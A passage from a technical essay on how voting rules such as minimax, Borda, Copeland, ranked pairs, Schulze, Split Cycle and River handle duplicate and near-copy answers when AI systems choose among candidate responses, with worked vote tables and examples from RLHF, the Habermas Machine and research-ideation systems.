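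Repeated answers also lose their value as evidence of correctness when one company submits the copies, because the repetition no longer comes from independent attempts reaching the same result. A method that rewards repetition, like the one Ji and colleagues tested, can therefore work well on a developer's own samples and still be easy to exploit when outsiders supply the answers. Minimax gives exact copies no credit in either case, so it discards useful evidence from a developer's own samples but offers some protection when outsiders submit copies.

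The text doesn't always show whether near-duplicate answers are deliberate. Two companies' models may produce similar replies without coordination, and one model may repeat itself by chance. Limiting each company to one reply avoids the need to judge intent. A company that copied the leading reply would then give up its own entry and create only a pair. A loop requires three versions, so two companies would have to copy the same leader to create one.

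## How other rules treat the same duplicates

Under minimax, exact copies can hurt the answer they copy but never help it. Given the same votes, some other rules reward copying and some ignore exact copies. Most of the systems described so far use a rule other than minimax, such as a knockout or a count of wins.

### Average win rate

One simple alternative adds up the votes each answer receives across all its comparisons. When every pair gets the same number of votes, this ranks the answers by average win rate. When the raters also rank consistently, it is the Borda count.

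Suppose 100 raters prefer answer a to answer b by 60 to 40. The system then adds b′, a slightly worse copy of b that every rater ranks directly below it.

| Votes for row over column | a | b | b′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60 | 60 | **120** |
| b | 40 | – | 100 | **140** |
| b′ | 40 | 0 | – | **40** |

The copy makes b the winner, although no rater has changed their mind about a and b. Minimax still picks a, which remains unbeaten.

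More copies can overcome a larger deficit. Suppose a share s of the raters prefer a to b, and the pool contains k versions of b that everyone ranks in the same order. Per rater, a receives ks votes and the best version of b receives k − s, so b wins if:

s < k/(k + 1)

Two versions of b can therefore overcome a majority of up to two thirds, and nine can overcome one of up to 90%.

Agreement among raters about which copy is better protects minimax but makes the average win rate vulnerable. If the raters instead tossed a coin between b and b′, each copy would get about 90 votes in total, and a would still win with 120.

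Bradley–Terry scores have the same weakness. The method chooses scores so that each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has the same number of votes, answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their total wins.

The problem also affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons, usually with Bradley–Terry, and then train a language model to earn high rewards. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this process on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using simulated preferences about colors. Three of five simulated people preferred blue to red. When the data covered only those two colors, the trained model almost always answered blue. The researchers then added green,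 which all five people ranked directly below red, and the model almost always answered red. The answer changed because red now had the highest Borda total, with 7 votes to blue's 6 and green's 2.

Copying a losing candidate can also change which of its rivals wins. In Tideman's example with 48 voters, the old Borda winner loses head to head to the copied candidate, while the new winner beats it. Adding the copy therefore reduces the old winner's votes and increases the new winner's.

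### Counting wins and knockouts

Copeland's rule picks the answer with the most wins. In the 60–40 example it chooses a, which has two wins to b's one. In Tideman's 27-rater example, minimax picks z, but Copeland returns a tie among the three versions w, x and y, because each has two wins and z has none. In the five-rater pool, Copeland never picks the rival that loses 3–2 to every copy.

Under Copeland, copies can change the result when no answer beats all the others. A slightly worse copy of b gives one more win to b and to every answer that beats b, but none to the answers that b beats. Suppose b beats c and d, c beats a and d, a beats b, and d beats a. Answers b and c tie with two wins each. Adding the copy gives b a third win and leaves c with two, so b wins. Tideman considers this less serious than the problem with Borda, because copies cannot make a Condorcet winner lose under Copeland.

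A knockout uses even less information, since it never compares most pairs of answers. In the 27-rater example, z can't win because it loses to every other answer. Whichever version meets z in the first round wins the tournament. For example, if w meets z, w advances, x beats y in the other match, and w beats x in the final. The draw decides which wording wins, but the winner always gives the explanation most raters prefer.

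The draw has more influence when different answers form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With three answers, one skips the first round and always wins, so each has a one-in-three chance under a random draw. Adding a copy of B fills the empty place in the first round. A now wins in two of the three possible draws and a version of B wins in the other, so A's chance doubles, B's stays the same, and C's falls to zero.

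If the matches in a knockout are noisy, copying an answer makes it more likely to win. Suppose a has a 60% chance of beating any version of b, independently in each match. If a faces seven versions of b in a bracket of eight, it has to win three matches in a row, so its chance of winning the knockout falls from 60% to 22%. Copying also helps the better answer. If the pool contains seven versions of a and one of b, b's chance falls from 40% to 6%.

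### Discounting defeats inside a loop

In the 27-rater example, ranked pairs, the Schulze method (also known as beat path) and Split Cycle all choose w, one of the versions. Tideman proposed ranked pairs in the same 1987 paper, and Holliday and Pacuit introduced Split Cycle.

Ranked pairs goes through the defeats from strongest to weakest, keeping each one unless it would complete a loop with those already kept. The winner is the answer with no kept defeat against it. Split Cycle discards the weakest defeat in every loop in the table and returns the answers that are then unbeaten.

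| Defeat | Votes | Ranked pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| x beats y | 20–7 | Keep | Keep |
| w beats x | 18–9 | Keep | Keep |
| y beats w | 16–11 | Skip: completes a loop | Discard: weakest in its loop |
| w, x and y each beat z | 15–12 | Keep all three | Keep all three |

Only w has no remaining defeat.

The Schulze rule compares chains of defeats. A chain is as strong as its weakest defeat, and one answer ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. The table below gives the strongest chain from each row's answer to each column's answer.

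| From row to column | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | – | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| x | 16 | – | 20 | 15 |
| y | 16 | 16 | – | 15 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

For example, w reaches y through x. That chain has defeats of 18 and 20 votes, so its strength is 18. The direct defeat of w by y has only 16 votes, so w ranks above y. Since w also ranks above x and z, it wins.

Under all three rules, a defeat counts for less if a chain of stronger defeats leads back the other way. Losing 16–11 to y doesn't rule out w, because w beats x and x beats y, both by larger margins. No such chain exists for z, which beats no other answer. In *The River Method*, Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) call an answer "immune" if every defeat against it has a return chain at least as strong. Split Cycle returns all the immune answers, while ranked pairs and Schulze choose among them.

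This also explains why exact copies can't make a Split Cycle winner lose. Suppose c wins and the system replaces it with several versions. The versions may beat one another in a loop, but at least one is still unbeaten within the set after Split Cycle discards the weakest defeat in each loop there. Any outsider that beats c beats that version by the same votes, and the return chains that protected c still exist, so that version wins. Copies don't give outsiders any stronger chains either, because a chain that passes through several versions can always be shortened to pass through only one.

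### Why restricting minimax is not enough

A simpler repair would be to apply minimax only to the top cycle, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside the group. In the 27-rater example, the top cycle is w, x and y, so z is excluded and minimax picks w.

The repair also works in the earlier pool of ten copies and 40 worse answers, where one judge casts one vote per pair. The top cycle there contains only copies, so even a random tie-break returns the best answer. In the five-rater pool, the top cycle also contains only copies, so the repair excludes the rival.

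It fails if an outsider beats the copies. Tideman's Example 5 has 27 voters, three clones and two outsiders, here called P and Q.

| Defeat | Votes |
|---|---|
| Copy 2 beats copy 3 | 19–8 |
| Copy 1 beats copy 2 | 18–9 |
| Copy 3 beats copy 1 | 17–10 |
| P beats Q | 16–11 |
| Each copy beats P | 15–12 |
| Q beats each copy | 14–13 |

All five answers belong to the top cycle, because the copies beat P, P beats Q, and Q beats the copies. The restriction therefore excludes none of them, and minimax picks P, with 15 votes against it. If we remove copy 1, copy 2 has at most 14 votes against it and wins instead. Tideman concludes that the strength of the loop among the clones must not affect the choice between a clone and an outsider.

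Ranked pairs keeps the defeats of copies 3 and 2, skips the defeat of copy 1, and then keeps the defeats of Q and P. Each of Q's three 14–13 wins over the copies would then complete a loop, so the rule skips all three and copy 1 wins. Schulze and Split Cycle also pick copy 1.

| Rule | 60–40 example with a worse copy of b | 27-rater example | Example 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax before copying | a | The copied answer | The copied answer |
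| Average win rate | b | w and x tie | Copies 1 and 2 tie |
| Copeland | a | w, x and y tie | Q |
| Minimax | a | z | P |
| Minimax within the top cycle | a | w | P |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | a | w | Copy 1 |

Copeland picks Q in Example 5 because Q gets three wins from beating three copies of the same answer.

### Worse versions and near-copies

A near-copy can still change the winner under these rules, even if every rater prefers the original. Suppose 13 raters compare b, c and d, along with b′, a weaker version of b.

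| Raters | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | d, b, b′, c |
| 4 | b, b′, c, d |
| 2 | c, d, b, b′ |
| 2 | c, b, d, b′ |

Eleven of the 13 raters rank the two versions next to each other. Without b′, the pool has a loop in which b beats c 9–4, c beats d 8–5, and d beats b 7–6. Ranked pairs skips d's win over b and picks b.

With b′ in the pool, d beats b′ and b′ beats c, both 9–4. These defeats are stronger than c's 8–5 win over d, so ranked pairs keeps them and skips c's win, which would complete a cycle. It can then keep the 7–6 defeat of b, so d wins. Adding b′ changes the Split Cycle result from b alone to a tie between b and d.

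River, the method Döring and colleagues propose, avoids this problem. It works like ranked pairs, except that once it has kept a defeat against an answer, it skips any others against that answer. Here it first keeps b's 13–0 win over b′, so it ignores d's win over b′. The chain from d to c never forms, and b wins. Döring and colleagues prove that, with a suitable way of ordering equal defeats, River's winner never changes when someone adds an answer that every rater places below an existing one. They show that ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle lack this property.

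Minimax has the same protection when each rater ranks consistently. A version that everyone ranks below b can't get more votes against any other answer than b does, so it can't increase another answer's worst defeat. It can't win either, because every rater votes for b over it. Minimax is therefore safer than ranked pairs when a pool contains many clearly worse drafts.

Delemazure shows that near-copies can also help each other. In one set of rankings, scaled to 100 raters, 87 raters place two near-copies side by side. One of the two wins under both ranked pairs and Schulze, but if we remove either one, a response outside the pair wins. We can add more raters who place the pair together until the share who separate them is as small as we like, and the effect remains.

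Near-copies cause fewer problems in simpler pools. If a Condorcet winner exists, at least one of any two near-copies can be removed without changing the result under any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, including minimax. Delemazure extends this to top cycles of up to three answers for rules such as ranked pairs and Schulze, if the number of voters is odd.

### A different rule called the "minimax winner"

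Papers on training AI from preferences often use "minimax winner" for a different rule, which chooses at random with calculated probabilities. This rule is also called the von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the name this way and cites Simpson and Kramer, among others.

Let m(x, y) be the margin by which x beats y, which is negative if x loses. A maximal lottery gives each answer x a probability p(x) such that, for every answer y:

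the sum of p(x) × m(x, y) over all answers x ≥ 0

The random pick therefore does at least as well, on average, as any fixed answer in a direct comparison. If the rule had to put all the probability on one answer and minimize that answer's worst loss, it would be the margins version of minimax. Because it can mix answers, its properties differ from those of minimax.

In the 27-rater example, the lottery picks w with probability 13/27, x with 5/27 and y with 9/27, and never picks z. In Example 5, a single version of the copied answer would win 5/9 of the time, Q 3/9 and P 1/9. Three versions share the same 5/9, so copying doesn't change any outsider's chance. Minimax picks P, the outsider with the lowest probability in the lottery.

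Swamy and colleagues prove that a model can approximate this rule by training against itself. The model produces several outputs, a judge compares them in pairs, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used this method in their color experiment, and the model answered blue almost every time, with or without green. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, the model gave each color about a third of the time, while a model trained with standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary color.

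Randomness makes sense for a model that will answer the same question for many people. It is less attractive when a system needs one answer, because the same votes can produce a different pick each time.

### Which copy wins

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study composition consistency, a stronger requirement than independence of clones. It also determines which member of a clone set should win, which independence of clones does not. A rule is composition consistent if it gives the same result as a two-stage choice that first treats each clone set as one candidate and then applies the rule again inside the winning set.

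In one example, there are 15 voters and four candidates, a, b, c and d, of which b and c are clones. The clones beat a 11–4, a beats d 10–5, and d beats the clones 9–6. Between the clones, b beats c 8–7. A two-stage choice would pick the clone set and then b, but Schulze and Split Cycle return a tie between b and c. Split Cycle discards the 8–7 defeat because it is the weakest in a larger loop, in which c beats a, a beats d, d beats b, and b beats c.

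Minimax also returns a tie here, because b and c each have nine votes against them in their worst defeat. If the versions differ by only a few words, choosing the wrong one does little harm. The choice matters more if one version contains a mistake that the other has corrected.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a well-known AI system, uses the Schulze method, a clone-independent rule, to choose among similar texts. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the system in 2024 to help groups with different political opinions find common ground. Participants write their views, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings.

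The participants then rank a smaller set of statements themselves and criticize the winner. The system drafts and selects revised versions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how Schulze is used to choose the winner again after the revision.

With rankings, the system doesn't have to decide whether one person's preference is stronger than another's, and participants can't gain influence by exaggerating. These advantages apply equally to minimax and Schulze. Schulze's independence of clones is a more specific advantage here, because the drafts all come from the same opinions and, as Delemazure notes, are often very similar.

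*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements participants endorsed. The tests removed parts of the system, so they show that holding an election helps, but not that Schulze works better than another rule.

At the stage where people ranked the statements themselves, minimax would have been nearly as safe against exact copies. Delemazure analyzed 2,581 sets of rankings from the project, each with five people and four statements. If three statements are exact copies in a loop, at least one of them has at most three votes against it. An outsider that loses to the copies has at least three votes against it, so it can tie with a copy under minimax but cannot win outright. The risk is greater in the larger pool of drafts, where five or more copies could make the outsider win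 outright.

In these rankings and in datasets from Scottish elections and figure skating, Delemazure found that the closer a candidate was to being a clone of another, the less likely its removal was to change the outcome. This was especially true for clone-independent rules.

A later system, *Habermolt* (2026), also uses Schulze but lets AI agents representing individual people both write and rank the statements. An agent can add a statement if it thinks an important position is missing. This makes deliberate copying possible, but under Schulze, exact copies of a losing statement can't make that statement win if every agent ranks them side by side.

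### What the safer rules cost

Clone-independent rules are harder to explain than minimax. Tideman thought that the failures of minimax had "extremely low probabilities" and that most electorates might reasonably prefer the simpler rule. That argument is weaker when software does the counting, or when the panel is so small that chance can easily create loops. The extra computation is also minor. Schulze takes roughly N³ simple steps for N answers, or 125,000 for 50 answers, while a judge would have to read 1,225 pairs to produce the table.

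Of these rules, River makes it easiest for a system to explain its choice, because the winner has exactly one chain of kept defeats to each other answer. In a ranking of 14 baseball teams, Döring and colleagues found that ranked pairs kept nearly every defeat, while River kept only 13.

Ties are a bigger problem. Split Cycle can return several winners even when no two defeats are equally strong. In a six-candidate example from Döring and colleagues, it returns three winners, and River and ranked pairs each choose a different one of them. With five raters and no tied votes, the winner of each pair gets three, four or five votes, so many defeats are equally strong and ranked pairs needs a rule for ordering them.

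In ranked pairs, the order in which equal defeats are considered can affect independence of clones. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, found an example with nine voters and seven candidates in which one candidate can win only if a copy of a different candidate is present. They fixed the problem by using one voter's ranking to order equal defeats. This gives that voter special influence, but Berker and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is also composition-consistent. If the rule instead returns every candidate that could win with some voter as the tie-breaker, it treats voters equally but loses composition consistency.

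Like Tideman's random-voter tie-break, the fix needs someone with a consistent ranking, and here the ranking must cover the whole pool. A system could ask a judge for one complete ranking and use it only to break ties, although position bias might then affect the result.

Ranked pairs and Schulze also lack some useful properties of minimax. If all raters rank consistently, adding raters who rank minimax's current pick first can't make it lose, because they never vote against it and can't reduce the votes against any other answer. Holliday and Pacuit show that such extra support can make an answer lose under either ranked pairs or Schulze. Both rules also lack minimax's immunity to spoilers. Split Cycle has both properties as well as independence of clones, which makes its extra ties easier to accept.

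None of these rules stops duplicates from getting extra chances to win by luck. If every vote is a coin toss, any rule that treats the answers alike picks one of the copies with probability equal to their share of the pool.

Clone independence can even increase the benefit of copying. In the earlier case of one rival, one vote per pair and random tie-breaks, three copies raise an answer's chance of winning from 60% to 82% under Split Cycle, about the same as under minimax. For an answer that starts with a 95% chance, copying slightly lowers that chance under minimax but raises it to 98% under Split Cycle.

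## Grouping duplicates before choosing

A system can keep minimax and handle duplicates by first grouping answers that make the same point. It then uses minimax to choose a group, and again to choose an answer from that group. This method works only if the system can recognize duplicates, which You-Rank-We-Rank and clone-independent voting rules do not require.

### Recognizing duplicates

If a question has a short final answer, software can match the responses. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) compares only the final answers and ignores the reasoning. Two responses to a multiple-choice question count as equivalent if they pick the same option, and two solutions to a math problem count as equivalent if their final answers are mathematically equal.

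For open-ended answers, systems often use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and treats the texts as duplicates if the result is above a threshold. An older method, TF-IDF, compares the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight.

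No similarity threshold suits every embedding model. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that merges items above 0.95. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) tried seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 and chose 0.65, although it sometimes merged related but distinct items. *HindSight* (2026) set its threshold at 0.96 because its embedding model gave texts about AI research similarities between 0.91 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 would have marked almost all of them as duplicates.

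A system can also ask an AI judge whether two answers are the same. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on AI-written hypotheses about biological mechanisms. They reworded some hypotheses and replaced one causal step in others. All three methods treated every reworded hypothesis as the same as the original. The table shows how often each method detected a replaced step.

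| Method | First cause replaced | Middle step replaced |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings | 8% | 0% |
| Judge with a written definition of "same" | 83% | 13% |
| Judge that checks the cause, route and outcome separately | 96% | 21% |

When the instructions didn't define "same mechanism", the judge noticed a new first cause only 38% of the time. The instructions therefore made a large difference, but even with the best ones, the judge usually missed a change in the middle of the chain.

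Swapping the order of the texts changed 3% of the verdicts on 180 pairs of unedited hypotheses, far fewer than in most of the earlier tests that asked which answer was better. Different judges and texts could explain part of that gap.

Other checks of AI judges give mixed results. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five responses by how the responses grouped by meaning. The AI judges gave the same score on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% for short factual questions. The most common mistake there was separating wordy refusals that meant the same thing. Long explanations are probably harder to group.

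### Two rounds of minimax

In the 27-rater example, the system groups the three explanations about money (w, x and y) and leaves the explanation about costs (z) on its own. The group beats z by 15 to 12.

The second round compares only the three versions, and w wins because its worst defeat is the smallest. The versions still beat one another in a cycle, but the cycle now affects only the choice of wording.

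Near-copies get slightly different votes against z, so the system needs a way to combine them. One option is to take an average:

votes for group G over group H = the average of v(g, h) over every g in G and every h in H

Averaging also reduces the effect of luck when votes are few. In the earlier example, where a good answer faced ten copies of a slightly worse one with five votes per pair, plain minimax picked the better answer about 28% of the time. If the system keeps only one of the ten copies, that rises to 68%. If it keeps them all and averages their results, the comparison between the two groups uses 50 votes, and the better answer wins about 92% of the time. The gain is smaller if raters have firm views, because their votes on the ten copies then largely repeat one another.

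### Keeping one answer from each group

Keeping one representative per group requires far fewer comparisons than averaging results across each group's members. Suppose a pool of 50 answers contains 12 groups, ten with four members and two with five. Comparing every pair of representatives takes 66 comparisons, while averaging over every pair of answers from different groups takes 1,145.

| Method | Pairs to compare |
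|---|---|
| No grouping | 1,225 |
| Compare all answers from different groups, then the members of the winning group | 1,151 to 1,155 |
| Compare one representative per group | 66 |
| Compare representatives, then the members of the winning group | 72 to 76 |
| Find the best member of every group, then compare those 12 | 146 |

With nine raters voting on every pair, 66 pairs need 594 votes instead of 11,025.

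Finding the groups with embeddings takes little computation, because the model processes each of the 50 answers once and software then compares the embeddings. Asking a judge about every pair instead would take 1,225 calls and cancel most of the saving from grouping.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a procedure that needs fewer comparisons. The system compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group. The answer joins the group with the best match, or starts a new group if no match is good enough. For 50 answers in 12 groups, this takes at most 522 comparisons, and fewer if some groups appear late.

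### When one word makes an answer wrong

Suppose a user asks how a central bank can reduce inflation. Answer p correctly says that the bank can raise interest rates. Answer p′ is identical except that it has "lower" in place of "raise". A third answer, r, describes another method correctly but less clearly. Six of nine raters rank the answers p, r, p′, and the other three rank them r, p, p′.

Without grouping, minimax picks p, which beats r by 6 to 3 and p′ by 9 to 0. An embedding model would probably put p and p′ in the same group. The group averages (6 + 0)/2 = 3 votes against r, while r averages (3 + 9)/2 = 6 votes against the group, so r wins although most raters prefer p. Choosing a representative of the group at random is little better, because r wins whenever the system keeps p′.

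This could also happen deliberately. If several companies submit answers, one of them could enter a damaged copy of the leading answer to lower the average of that answer's group.

A better approach is to hold the contest within each group first. Here p beats p′ by 9 to 0, represents the group and then beats r by 6 to 3. In the pool of 50, this takes 146 comparisons instead of the 72 to 76 needed when only the winning group has an internal contest. If the raters vote independently on each pair, a version that wins its group by luck gets no unfair advantage in the next round, because new votes decide its comparisons with the other groups' winners.

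The contest within the group works only if the raters notice the error. If they miss it when comparing the two versions side by side, they may prefer the wrong one because it reads slightly better.

A system that has already collected all the votes can use them to check its groups. Near-copies should get similar results against the same response outside the group. In this example, p and p′ differ by six votes out of nine in their results against r, which is a good reason to separate them.

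*Lean Refactor* (2026) uses embeddings and a judge to remove duplicate strategies for simplifying computer-checked proofs. If a new strategy's similarity to its closest match is at least 0.9, the system merges the two without using the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the new strategy with the ten most similar ones. The researchers inspected borderline cases by hand and found that pairs above 0.9 were almost always paraphrases.

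For choosing among answers, the shortcut should probably be reversed. The judge should check pairs of very similar answers, because they could differ by a single decisive error. Software alone could separate answers with very low similarity.

### Chains of similar answers

An answer that is similar to two others can link them even if they have little in common. Suppose one answer attributes inflation to too much money, another to rising costs, and a third to both. The third might have a similarity of 0.96 to each of the others, which have a similarity of only 0.88 to each other.

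*ElephantBroker* joins any two items whose similarity is above the threshold and treats all connected items as one group. All three answers would end up together, and the system would keep only the one with the highest score, so a vote between groups would never compare two opposing explanations.

Comparing each answer with a single representative limits these chains, but the result depends on the order of the answers. If the mixed answer comes first, both of the others join it. If the answer about money comes first, the mixed answer joins it and the answer about costs starts a new group. A stricter method groups answers only if every pair is above the threshold.

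Under minimax, missing a duplicate usually does less harm than merging two different answers. Suppose the system recognizes w and x as duplicates in the 27-rater example but misses y. Answer w beats x and represents the pair. Answer y beats both w and z, so the explanation about money still wins. The same explanation wins whichever two versions the system groups, because exact copies can cause harm only when at least three remain.

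A strict threshold therefore makes sense for small pools. In a large pool, it may leave three or more versions of the same answer ungrouped, and the original problem can return.

### Tideman's objection

Tideman considered a similar remedy in 1987. A rule could search the voters' rankings for clones, hold a contest within each clone set, and remove all but the winner of each set before choosing among the remaining candidates. He rejected the idea because it would lack what he called "coherence".

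He treats every possible election as a point on a map, positioned by the share of voters who hold each ranking. A voting rule divides the map into regions, one for each winner. A rule that first checks for clones uses one method where it finds them and another where it doesn't, so the borders between winners become ragged wherever the method changes.

In the 27-rater example, suppose one of the six raters who ranked the answers w, x, y, z moves z above y. That rater now places z between x and y, so w, x and y no longer form a clone set. A rule that searched for exact clones would find none, apply plain minimax to all four answers, and pick z instead of w. Yet every rater still ranks w and z in the same order as before, and w still beats z by 15 to 12.

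Grouping by text avoids this particular jump because the three versions stay together however the raters vote. The group now beats z by an average of 14⅔ votes to 12⅓, and answer w still wins.

However, a small change in the text can now cause a similar jump. If an edit lowers the similarity of two answers from 0.91 to 0.89 and the threshold is 0.90, they move into separate groups and the winner may change. Someone who wanted to avoid a merger could edit a copy until its similarity to the original fell just below the threshold.

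A system can repeat the calculation with several thresholds. If the same explanation wins each time, the exact threshold doesn't matter for that prompt. If the winner changes, a person or a more careful judge can check the answers that moved between groups.

### Giving duplicates less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a method without a threshold in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. It applies to the reward models used in RLHF.

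Approximate clones are two answers that are very close by some measure of distance, such as the distance between their embeddings, and that every rater values almost equally. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if adding a copy changes the learned scores by as little as we like, provided the copy is close enough to the original. The copy's score must also be close to the original's. These conditions only have to hold when the data accurately reflect the raters' preferences on every pair, because otherwise a copy might add useful information.

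The standard method, a Bradley–Terry model with a penalty for extreme scores, fails this test because it ranks answers by average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three groups of raters. The largest group, with 40% of the raters, tends to rank the answers a, b, c. The other two, with 30% each, tend to rank them c, a, b and b, c, a. The table adds up each answer's share of the votes against every answer in the pool, counting a comparison with itself as one half.

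| Answer | Total before copying c | Total after copying c |
|---|---|---|
| a | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| Copy of c | – | 1.91 |

Answer b gets 64% of the votes against c, while a gets only 45%. Adding a second version of c therefore helps b more than a, and b overtakes a. Minimax would pick a with or without the second version, because only 55% of the votes go against a in its worst defeat, compared with 64% for each of the others.

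The proposed remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the pool has answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy of the (1, 1) answer at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the weights of the other two answers fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

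The method multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both answers. It then ranks the answers by a weighted win rate:

weighted win rate of x = the sum of (weight of y) × (share of votes for x over y) over all answers y

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each rater's opinion changes gradually as the answer changes. A close copy shares its original's weight and gets similar votes, so the sum hardly changes. The proof doesn't cover the answer about interest rates, because changing one word made the raters reject it.

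Another experiment applied the method to answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of rater with different interests. Each dataset contained 1,000 comparisons. The second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to the food descriptions.

With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art had the highest once restaurants were included. With the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same.

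The raters' stated interests explain the change. If they followed those interests exactly, art would beat food by 70% to 30%, and food would beat romance by 60% to 40%. Adding more descriptions of food therefore helps art and hurts romance. Minimax would pick romance in both cases, because its worst defeat is 60%, compared with 70% for both art and food.

The study covered one prompt, with simulated raters and topics chosen to create a clear contrast. Procaccia and colleagues say it shows how clones can cause a problem but not how often they do. Each description also appeared in only one comparison, while the theorem assumes plenty of data on every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers to get more comparisons for each group.

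### Why these weights don't help minimax

An average win rate adds up results, so two copies with half the weight each count about as much as one answer with full weight. Under minimax, losing to several copies already counts no more than losing to one, so the weights have nothing to correct there, and the damage comes from defeats between copies.

Suppose we multiply each defeat by the weight of the answer that caused it. In the 27-rater example, the three versions might each have a weight of 1/6 and z a weight of 1/2. Every answer's worst defeat, including z's, comes from one of the three versions, so all the scores shrink by the same factor and z still wins.

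The weights can create a problem that plain minimax doesn't have. Suppose 100 raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, B to C by 70 to 30, and C to A by 55 to 45. If the three answers have equal weights, A wins under both weighted and plain minimax. If a copy of A is added, it takes half of A's weight.

| Answer | Weighted worst defeat before copying A | Weighted worst defeat after copying A |
|---|---|---|
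| A | **55 × 1/3 = 18.3** | 55 × 1/3 = 18.3 |
| B | 60 × 1/3 = 20 | **60 × 1/6 = 10** |
| C | 70 × 1/3 = 23.3 | 70 × 1/3 = 23.3 |

Copying A makes A's win over B look less important, so B becomes the winner. Under plain minimax, a single exact copy can't change the winner this way.

It would make more sense to reduce a defeat more when the two answers are more similar. Defeats among w, x and y would then count for little, while z's defeat would keep most of its strength. This would work like grouping without a sharp threshold, but there seem to be no tests of it.

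### Systems that remove duplicates

Some AI systems for scientific research already remove similar ideas before or during a tournament. According to Byun and colleagues, a system built by Si and colleagues removes research ideas whose embeddings are too similar, then has an AI judge rank the rest. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) also uses an embedding filter and a tournament with an AI judge. It measures variety by the share of ideas that pass the filter, and uses the tournament separately to measure quality.

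Google's Co-Scientist proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess that updates after each match. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a "proximity agent" that measures how similar the hypotheses are. The system uses these similarity measurements to group related ideas and remove duplicates.

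The same measurements help decide which hypotheses to compare, and similar ones are more likely to be paired. This is useful for choosing between close alternatives, but if minimax uses raw vote counts, the extra votes would exaggerate the defeats between near-copies.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the proximity agent by comparing its similarity score for each pair of hypotheses, from 1 to 5, with the pair's difference in quality. The differences were consistently small for pairs that scored 4 or 5 and varied much more for pairs that scored 1 or 2. This suggests that the groups contain hypotheses of similar quality, though two very different hypotheses can be equally good. The test doesn't show whether removing duplicates changes which hypothesis wins.

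Some evidence suggests that avoiding repetition helps earlier, when a system decides which ideas to explore. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) studied AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising findings in data. They changed its search to skip hypotheses that earlier results already made predictable and to favor those least similar to previous ones. Across five subjects, the number of findings that were still surprising in light of earlier results rose by about 31% on average. The gain came from improving the search and involved no vote between competing answers.

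The effect of grouping on minimax would be easy to measure in a system that stores a full table of votes. Researchers could apply minimax to the same votes with and without grouping, and would need new human judgments only to compare the two winners on prompts where they differ.
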